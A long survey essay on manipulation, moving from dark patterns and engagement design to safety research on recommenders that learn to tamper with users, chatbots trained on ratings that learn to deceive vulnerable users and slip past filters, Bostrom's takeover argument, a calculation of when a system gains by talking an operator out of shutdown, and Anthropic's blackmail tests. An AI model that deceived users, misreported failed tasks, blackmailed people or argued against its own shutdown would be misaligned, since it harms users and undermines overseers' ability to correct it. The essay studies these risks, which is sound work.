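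In the control group 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those shown mild dark patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) counted people who abandoned the survey as refusals, which lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. The mild version added about 14 or 15 percentage points, roughly ten times the 1.4 points that DellaVigna and Linos found for the average government nudge. The comparison is loose, because a dark pattern can succeed by briefly confusing people, while a nudge has to get them to do something. People who sign up by mistake may also cancel later.

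The aggressive version annoyed people and the mild version did not, which suggests that companies have more to gain from mild tricks. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to mild tricks. Raising the price of the plan barely changed how many people accepted it, a sign that the screens influenced the decision more than the offer did.

A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Shaming language worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act at once did not raise sales. These results make the shop survey a doubtful measure of harm. Low-stock messages, timers and limited-time messages made up 1,113 of its 1,818 instances, or 61%, and they rely on the kind of urgency that failed in the experiment. The most damaging designs were rare in the survey, perhaps partly because a text search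 at the checkout is a poor way to find them.

### Designs that keep people scrolling

Engagement design is meant to capture people's time and attention more than to prompt a purchase. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, removing the natural place to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes. Variable rewards arrive unpredictably. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons keep pecking far longer when food comes after an unpredictable number of pecks, and slot machines work in much the same way. A feed that mixes dull posts with an occasional delightful one gives people a similar reason to keep looking.

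These designs affect behaviour. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues had some of their 76 participants turn autoplay off, and those people watched less per day and for shorter stretches. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to cut their phone use and let them set their own limits. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model and doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from any particular design feature.

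The hidden-influence account does not clearly condemn any of this. Viewers can see the next episode starting, just as Uber's drivers could see the next ride. Variable rewards come closer to hidden influence, because users see the posts but not that the company has tuned the mixture to bring them back. A critic who still finds autoplay manipulative has to either drop the requirement that the influence be hidden or rely directly on the second half of autonomy, arguing that people spend hours in a way they would not endorse on reflection. The evidence from *Digital Addiction* supports the second argument better than it supports any claim about concealment.

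### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Facebook's 2012 experiment is a good test of the claim that manipulation is wrong even when it has little effect. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Hancock later co-wrote the objection about autonomy described above. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. Facebook then gave each positive post a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted from some users' News Feeds on any given viewing, and did the same with negative posts for other users. Control groups had the same share of posts omitted at random.

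Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote updates with 0.1 percentage points fewer positive words, about one word in a thousand. The effect size was *d* = 0.02, which puts the average affected user at about the 51st percentile of the control group. Some other effects were as small as *d* = 0.001. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that even an effect that small would have come to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. But they measured emotion by counting words, which is a weak guide to how people feel, partly because the software couldn't recognise "not happy" as negative.

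Facebook's experiment can have noticeably changed almost nobody's mood, but people were still angry when they found out. They had good reason on the hidden-influence account, because Facebook set out to change what people felt without telling them, and used a general human weakness for catching other people's moods. Defenders such as the legal scholar Michelle Meyer answered that Facebook already filtered everybody's feed, and that it is odd to accept a company's untested choices but object when it tests them. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only to the experiment. Susser and colleagues can accept it, since their complaint also covers ordinary ranking wherever a company conceals its purpose in the same way.

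### Dark patterns in language models

A chatbot can manipulate users through conversation, as a website can through the design of its buttons. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 660 prompts, 110 for each of six categories. Two of the categories are brand bias, which means favouring the developer's own products, and user retention, which means trying to make the user feel attached, for instance by posing as a friend. The other four are sycophancy, anthropomorphism (claiming human feelings or experiences), harmful generation, and sneaking, which means quietly changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to reword or summarise.

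The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies and had three language models judge the answers. The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. Rates ranged from 30% to 61% by model, with Anthropic's models lowest. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

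Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to draw out the behaviour, for example by having a lonely user ask the chatbot to be a friend, so the 48% doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. One of the judges also came from the company whose models scored best, though the researchers compared the judges' ratings with human ones. Not all the categories fit the hidden-influence account. Harmful generation isn't influence over the user, and a user who asks a chatbot for friendship may know exactly what they are getting. Sneaking fits well, except that the account requires intent and a model may distort a summary without anyone having planned it.

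A later study, *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), looked at whether people notice manipulation by showing 34 participants manipulative and neutral chatbot replies side by side. Participants often noticed cues such as exaggerated agreement, but sometimes took the same behaviour for ordinary helpfulness. If this holds more widely, a chatbot can influence people covertly without concealing anything on the screen.

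### Guilt trips in the open

Critics of the hiddenness condition point to cases of open manipulation. Barnhill's example is the blatant guilt trip. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that he can beat her to a promotion.

Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure is coercion if the target can't resist it. If the target can resist but gives in, they have acted on bad reasons, but the decision is still their own. Susser and colleagues suspect that most apparent cases of open manipulation are failed attempts at hidden manipulation, and they are willing to call a person who keeps making such attempts "manipulative".

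The dilemma is too simple because resistance comes in degrees. A recovering alcoholic may be able to refuse a drink eleven times out of twelve, and "coercion" is an odd name for what Gorin's employee does the twelfth time, since he doesn't threaten anything. Susser and colleagues also assume that once people know about an influence they can weigh it like any other reason, but knowing about a bias is often not enough to overcome it. Their better reply is that we can still condemn open guilt trips as cruelty or exploitation. But accepting that reply means accepting that the woman who brings up a crash each time her father reaches for his car keys, and the chatbot that says it will be lonely, may not be manipulating anyone.

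### Doubts about companies' power

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies have made modifying behaviour central to the modern economy. The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that critics like her take the companies' sales pitch at face value. He argues that firms that sell advertising have good reason to exaggerate their power over minds, and that most of their real power comes from monopoly.

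The evidence for precise psychological control is weak. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that advertisements matched to people's personalities drew more clicks and purchases. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's own software had influenced who saw which advertisement, so the groups were not comparable. Shortly before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. Over three months these people spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

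Susser and colleagues' argument assumes less than Zuboff's. They call her concept too big to use with precision, and they say their case against Cambridge Analytica doesn't depend on whether the company swung an election. They also call it incontrovertible that its efforts worked "at some level", but their article gives no evidence for this. Their argument is safer without that claim, because it only requires that companies try to steer people in secret, by means a reasonable person would expect to succeed.

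The dark-pattern experiments are better evidence on that last condition than anything about psychological profiles. Luguri and Strahilevitz more than doubled sign-ups with screens that were the same for everyone in a group. A company that wants to bypass its customers' judgement may not need to know anything about them, and a law that only restricted the use of personal data would still allow those screens.

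## The safety position: systems that learn to manipulate from their training

Every screen in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment had a designer who knew what it was for. Safety researchers also worry about manipulation that a system learns in training without anyone designing it. The company that built the system may have no document describing the tactic and no employee who knows about it, so a regulator looking for a plan may not find one.

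### A recommender with two clips

An invented example shows how a system could learn to manipulate from its training. A video app shows a user one clip at a time, either news or outrage, and is trained with a reward of one point per click. A calm user clicks a news clip with probability 0.5 and an outrage clip with probability 0.4. Each outrage clip also has a 0.5 chance of making a calm user permanently agitated, and agitated users click outrage clips with probability 0.9. Agitation doesn't affect how often users click news clips, and the app can tell from recent behaviour whether a user is agitated.

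An app that maximizes only the next click will show news, which users click with probability 0.5, rather than outrage, which they click with probability 0.4. Over two clips, showing news twice earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks. Showing outrage first earns only 0.4, but it agitates half the users, who then click on more outrage with probability 0.9. The app then shows those users outrage again and the others news, so the second clip earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, for a total of 1.1.

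The gap widens as the app counts further ahead:

| What the app does | Expected clicks over 2 clips | Expected clicks over 10 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Shows news throughout | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Shows outrage once, then the better clip for each user's mood | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Shows outrage until the user is agitated, with news last for anyone still calm | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Shows outrage once, if its training ignores the effect on mood | 0.9 | 4.9 |

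The third plan is the best one available, and over ten clips it leaves all but about 1 in 500 users agitated. Nobody has told the app to upset people. Even without any concept of agitation, it can learn this plan from data in which people who saw outrage early clicked more later.

The last row shows what happens if training scores the app as though every user stayed calm. Outrage followed by news then earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 for news twice, so the incentive disappears. Most technical proposals in this field are ways of achieving this in a real system.

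Even a weak influence can create an incentive to manipulate. If an outrage clip agitates a calm user with probability *p*, showing it once at the start beats news over *n* clips whenever 0.4 × *p* × (*n* − 1) is more than 0.1. Over two clips, *p* has to exceed 0.25, but over 101 clips it only has to exceed 0.0025, or 1 in 400. The experiment in which a chronological feed produced no measurable change in people's political attitudes therefore doesn't rule out such an incentive. However, training needs more data to find a weaker effect, and the calculation assumes that agitation never fades.

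### Drawing the incentive

Researchers use diagrams to find such incentives before anyone trains a system. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a causal influence diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for the quantities that training maximises, and structure nodes for the other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it chooses, and any other arrow shows that one thing affects another.

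In the diagram of the video app, the first clip is a decision and the clicks are utilities. One arrow runs from the first clip to the first click. Another runs from the first clip to the user's mood, and a third from the mood to the second click. The company wants the first path, which rewards the app for showing something people like, but the second path also rewards it for changing the user's mood.

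An instrumental control incentive exists on a variable when the system's influence on that variable, taken separately from its other effects, makes a difference to its expected utility. Formally, the condition for a variable *X* is

𝔼[*U*(*X*_d)] ≠ 𝔼[*U*]

for every optimal policy and some decision *d*. The right-hand side is the utility that the best policy earns. The left-hand side is what the same policy would earn if *X* took the value it would have had under *d*. In the app, the best policy over two clips earns 1.1. If the app followed that policy but the user's mood stayed as news would have left it, the total would be 0.9. The two differ, so the app has an instrumental control incentive on mood.

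Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram without any numbers can show whether such an incentive is possible. The diagram allows one on *X* if and only if arrows lead from the decision through *X* to a utility node. A company can therefore use the test early, when it knows roughly what affects what but hasn't measured anything. But the diagram is the same whether agitation raises the click rate to 0.9 or to 0.51, so it can't show whether changing the user is worthwhile. It can also be difficult to draw because, as Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on characterising manipulation, a person's preferences are hard to separate cleanly from their beliefs.

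Everitt and colleagues also use the test to suggest a redesign. Developers could reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, which developers might achieve by training the separate model on posts offered one at a time.

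### Tampering with users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply these diagrams to the kind of recommender that recent research describes. Such a system usually records what each user clicked, and has no direct information about why. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records for the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

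Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's hidden interests to the diagram as a separate node. Recommendations can change those interests, and the interests affect later clicks, which determine the reward. This path may give the system an incentive to change users' interests, even though nothing in its records represents them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the result user tampering.

They also distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper and one that does. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. By this test, the two-clip app exploits tampering when it opens with outrage, because in that other world it would have opened with news. The definition is precise but hard to apply to a real platform, since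 nobody can retrain the system in a world where content has no effect on people.

They tested the idea with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. The simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Partisan users who saw content from the opposing side became more likely to click on their own side's content afterwards, a rule that simplified findings that opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender learned to use its first recommendations to find out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly content from the other side, which earned few clicks but made the user more partisan, and in the second half of the session it showed content from the user's own side. It didn't do this with centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift. It used the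 same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is evidence about the learning method and not about social media users. They also found that a crude alternative did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. They see this as a reason for concern, because training repeatedly settled on tampering when a safer policy would have earned nearly as many clicks. But it also suggests that a company might sometimes give up tampering without losing many clicks.

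### Incentives that a training method hides

The app with two clips goes wrong only when it counts clicks beyond the next one, so an obvious remedy is to make it count only the next click. Researchers call such a system myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that myopia is harder to guarantee than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data, such as when a recommender changes who uses a site or what those people like. These changes can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

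Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve the system's score but the training method gives the system no tendency to learn it. For example, agitating people would bring a myopic recommender more clicks later, but its training doesn't credit it with those clicks. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive without changing how the system is scored.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn, much as an outrage clip loses clicks now and gains them later. A myopic agent should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the agents rarely did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large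 populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, because learners that happened to cooperate had earned more by the time they were compared, and so they survived.

A hidden incentive can also emerge without selection over time. A version of Q-learning that counted only immediate rewards, with no population, still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated it was often also collecting the reward for having cooperated the turn before. As a result, its estimates for the present move included the benefit of the earlier one.

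In a simulated news site, population-based training produced recommenders that were more accurate and that changed users' interests faster and further. This happened only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak systems can't exploit the incentive to change users' interests. Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

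Companies could recreate this selection by hand. If a platform tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the highest engagement after three months, it favours versions that changed users in ways that raised engagement, even if each version was myopic. Hanson and Kysar expected market competition to work in much the same way.

### Training a system to ignore its effect on people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the difficulty of writing down which moods or opinions a system should encourage. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate when it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence over it can easily cause harm. They propose training the system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

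The developers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the system took it. They then score every possible action as though the delicate part had developed that way. If *Z* is the delicate part, *a* a possible action and *ā* the default, the system maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*_ā) instead of *U*(*a*, *Z*_a). In the video app, *Z* is the user's mood and the default is news. Opening with outrage then scores 0.9 and opening with news scores 1.0, as in the last row of the table.

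Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, because it is scored as if the person were still on the short path whatever it does. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

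The accident case is meant to show flexibility, but it points to a gap when the delicate thing is a person's state of mind. An app trained this way would have no incentive to agitate a calm user, but it would still show outrage-provoking content to a user who was already agitated when they opened it. Susser and colleagues object to exploiting people's weaknesses regardless of who caused them. A feed that finds insecure teenagers and shows them whatever they can't stop watching could therefore pass this safety test and still be manipulative on the ethicists' account.

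Removing the incentive doesn't always prevent the change either. Suppose calm users click outrage clips with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. An app that ignores mood will now show outrage because it earns more clicks straight away, and half of its users will be agitated after one clip. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They don't know how to prove that something is stable. In a simulation adapted from Krueger and colleagues, users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed this drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

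The method also needs a great deal of information. Developers can't determine by experiment how much of an outcome passed through the delicate part, except for effects over a single step, so they need a simulation of users or strong assumptions. They also have to observe users' beliefs or moods at least partly and decide which of these count as delicate, which is a moral question.

### How people would have changed anyway

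People's tastes change even without a recommender, so judging whether a system changed someone requires a baseline, an estimate of how that person would have changed otherwise. The simplest baseline assumes they would have stayed the same. This is easy to compute, but Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on their own, and a system relying on an old model of that user would keep showing them very little politics. Krueger and colleagues add that nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They consider having no incentive to change people different from, and often better than, having an incentive to keep them the same.

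A second possibility is a policy that the developers trust, such as an editor's selection. The method then depends on how well justified that trust is. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from an ideal case, in which a person's preferences develop with the ability to see and take in all the available content. Since no one can do this, they use a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

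The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a system. Suppose the video app has agitated a user by the tenth clip and now shows them outrage, which they click with probability 0.9. One measure of the shift, similar to the one Carroll and colleagues use, subtracts from 0.9 the probability that the same person would have clicked under the baseline. If the baseline is the user's original calm state, that probability is 0.4 and the shift is 0.5. But a random feed shows outrage half the time, so it agitates a calm user with probability 0.25 at each clip, and after nine clips it has agitated about 92% of them. Measured against the random feed, the shift is only about 0.04. The random baseline treats nearly all the agitation as natural, because the harm comes from the available clips as well as from how the app selects them.

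Carroll and colleagues combine several baselines to reduce this risk. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict, before deployment, how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then train the recommender on the sum of three scores: ordinary engagement, how engaging its choices would have been under the user's initial preferences, and how engaging they would have been under the natural shifts.

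In a simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement but −0.08 against users' initial preferences, having pushed most users towards similar tastes. With the combined objective, it scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 against initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a business that depends on advertising would probably consider large. The improvement on initial preferences was partly to be expected, since the training rewarded it. They also chose the simulated world so that a recommender trained for long-term engagement would act on its incentive to change people. More encouragingly, the approach worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users, which is closer to what a company could do.

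Carroll and colleagues' method flags any shift in users' preferences that differs from the baselines, including good ones, such as when a recommender leads someone to discover opera. They accept this for the sake of caution, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Conversational systems don't need a long horizon to learn manipulation, because a chatbot can earn a good rating for the misleading message itself, whereas the video app's benefit from agitating someone comes with a later clip. Developers have reasons to train on user ratings, which cost nothing to collect and show what individual people like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

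They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new ones, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them.
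- In booking chats, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did.
- In political chats, users revealed an opinion in the way they asked a question.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, told people that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

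The first experiments were set up so that every user would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable". Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent and gave low ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them.

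This follows from the ratings. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would lose points with 98 users in 100, and one that encouraged nobody would miss the points available from the other two, so a chatbot has to tell the groups apart to get the highest score. Calo worried that firms would find each customer's weak point. Here the chatbot learns to do so through training, without any firm looking for it.

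Paid raters are a safer source of feedback in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't adapt to a particular rater's weaknesses.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. But they improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was gone.

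The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In booking chats, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to detect, since a user who gets no ticket will eventually discover the lie but may never question the advice. In other settings, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

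Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training on ratings. When only 2% of users were gameable, the tests found no difference from the original model, because they didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Using a language model to check conversations like those used in training caught blatant cases better, but it could miss the subtler booking and advice tactics. Outside auditors can't easily run this check because they don't have the company's training conversations.

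Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. In some cases it also showed a willingness to deceive people for their own supposed benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone.

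The study's main limitation is that its users were simulated. The researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The results show that if some people reward harmful answers, and something in the conversation identifies those people, training can teach a chatbot to recognise them. The simulation can't establish how many real users behave like this or how reliably a chatbot could recognise them.

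Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters on factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, that flattered users excessively. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Both cases are milder than the therapy result because neither involved a model singling out vulnerable people.

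## The safety position: systems that manipulate people to reach their own goals

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained misled users because the users rewarded them for it. Safety researchers also worry that a system will manipulate people because they are in its way, especially people whose job is to correct it by rejecting its work, retraining it or switching it off. If the system can change those people's minds, they won't use the technical controls, even if all the controls work.

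### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers which abilities a machine would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom calls them "superpowers", and a system has one only if it substantially outdoes the rest of civilisation combined in that area. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wants.

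The argument also has to explain why a system would use such an ability against people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, explains this with two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's abilities largely don't determine its final goals, so a very capable system could pursue something trivial or harmful. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. Staying switched on is one such step, so even a system whose only goal is to prove theorems has a reason to avoid shutdown, without any hostility toward people.

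In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only later. Manipulation suits the secret stage because it requires little more than conversation, and the people the system wins over can do what it can't.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that intelligence brings this much power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans brought no such power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but little control over what the mouse does.

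Writers on persuasion disagree along similar lines. *levels of superpersuasion* suggests that AI persuasion may have a low ceiling because much human persuasion is really exchange. A car salesman can offer a drive in a nice car and an employer can offer a salary, but a system with only words can offer neither. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage would be enough, because the leading chatbots already talk to almost a billion people and skilled politicians have often seized power in troubled times. However, avoiding correction is a very different task from taking over a country, and a system may only have to persuade one operator to wait until next week.

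### The switch and the operator

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains corrigibility with the example of a person who wants to shut an AI system down. Corrigibility roughly means that a system lets people correct it. The system would violate it by disabling the switch, and also by talking the person out of wanting to press it. If the system talks the person out of it, the switch still works, the person is still free to press it, and an engineer who inspects the equipment will find nothing wrong.

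A small calculation shows when talking is worth the system's while. Suppose that all that counts for the system is finishing its project, and that the operator will shut it down first with probability *p*. If the system argues for more time, an operator who was going to shut it down relents with probability *s*. But an operator who was going to leave it running may find the argument alarming and shut it down, with probability *d*. The chance of finishing is 1 − *p* if the system keeps quiet and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p* × *s* if it argues. Arguing is therefore the better choice whenever

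*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *d*.

If shutdown is 50% likely, an argument against it is worth trying only if it is more likely to persuade the operator than to alarm them. If shutdown is 90% likely, the argument is worth trying even if it is up to nine times as likely to alarm as to persuade. Once the operator has definitely decided on shutdown, any chance of success is enough. The incentive to manipulate is therefore strongest when people have already decided that the system needs correcting. Disabling the off switch involves a similar gamble, but anyone who discovers the attempt will be alarmed, whereas a failed argument can pass for ordinary advice.

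The conclusion assumes that the system values only the project. A system that also valued the operator making a well-informed decision would have some reason not to mislead them. Developers would like to build such systems, but it is hard to say exactly which advice counts as manipulation. Byrnes also worries about a slower process, in which a system follows society's norms but gradually shifts them until they permit what it was trying to do. In that case, there might be no single conversation that anyone could identify as manipulative.

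### Ends and deception without consciousness

The terms "own ends" and "pursue" can describe a system's behaviour alone. An outcome is one of a system's ends if the system keeps moving towards it as circumstances change, just as a chess program finds another route to checkmate when its opponent blocks the first. The end is the system's own if nobody who built or used the system intended it.

A system can also set its own intermediate goals while pursuing a goal someone else gave it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that agents already do this, for example when they download a software library to solve a coding problem. This is usually harmless and is a large part of what makes agents useful, but it means that a system could choose to manipulate someone as a step towards the goal its user set.

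*AI Deception* (2025) similarly counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. Leaving something out can count as a signal. The definition doesn't depend on what the signaller thinks, so an orchid that looks like a female wasp counts as deceiving the male wasps that pollinate it.

The word "systematically" helps separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content. An assistant that reports 30 of every 100 failed tasks as finished and 30 of every 100 finished tasks as failed is merely unreliable. If it instead reports 30 failed tasks as finished but only one finished task as failed, most of its errors help get its work accepted. If people then accept work they should have rejected, this counts as deception under the definition, even if nobody can tell what caused the pattern.

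Summerfield and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a deceiver must also have an accurate picture of the facts while giving a false one. They praise a formal definition of deception that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023. The higher standard matters for judging whether a model lied, but the functional standard is more useful to an operator deciding whether to rely on a system's reports, because the operator is misinformed either way. Neither standard covers all manipulation, since a system could talk its operator out of a shutdown without saying anything false.

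### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a set of tests called *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known one, a model plays an AI assistant working towards a goal for a fictional company. It reads in an email that an employee who could block that goal is having an affair with a colleague. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because it works through threats. Safety researchers still care about the result because the model used private information about a person to remove an obstacle without being told to. The same ability would help a model stop an operator from shutting it down.

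Summerfield and colleagues note that, according to the study's supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The tests therefore show what models can do under these conditions, but give little idea of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They compare research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and her trainers were delighted when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found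 that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

Some critics think that the scheming reported in fictional scenarios could be instruction following with a sinister plot. In these experiments, a researcher gives a model a goal, writes an unethical route to it into the story, and reports scheming when the model takes that route. The critics suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers between the two, its behaviour has the same structure as many published results on scheming, but nobody would find it frightening.

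They also object to the language of these studies. A model can play many characters, so they compare it to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly on stage. The performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or how they will behave at home.

Their clearest example of exaggeration is a story about GPT-4 manipulating a real person. According to its system card, which OpenAI published to describe the model's testing and risks, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and pretended to be blind. Many people have repeated the story as an example of an AI deceiving someone to reach its goal, but they seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website on the model's behalf.

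Defenders of the blackmail tests accept much of this as advice for studies that estimate how often something happens. But they say these tests were meant to find any situation in which a model breaks the rules its developer claims it follows, and one clear violation disproves a claim that it never does. They also respond to the comparison with actors by arguing that, if models play characters, the helpful assistant matters most because users mostly deal with that character. The model's ability to play other characters doesn't make someone who receives a blackmail email from the assistant any safer.

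The reply about purpose seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from the tests. The reply about characters works only if the assistant in the story behaves like the assistant in real offices, which is the point in dispute.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes experiments that reused the blackmail scenario while changing particular facts and goals. They mainly tested a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B with extra training to make it accept facts stated in its prompt. In the default scenario, which gave the model no goal, it used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs (11%). When the researchers added a statement that the scenario was real, the count was 8, 13 or 20 out of 120, depending on where in the prompt they put it. Differences of that size could easily be chance, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

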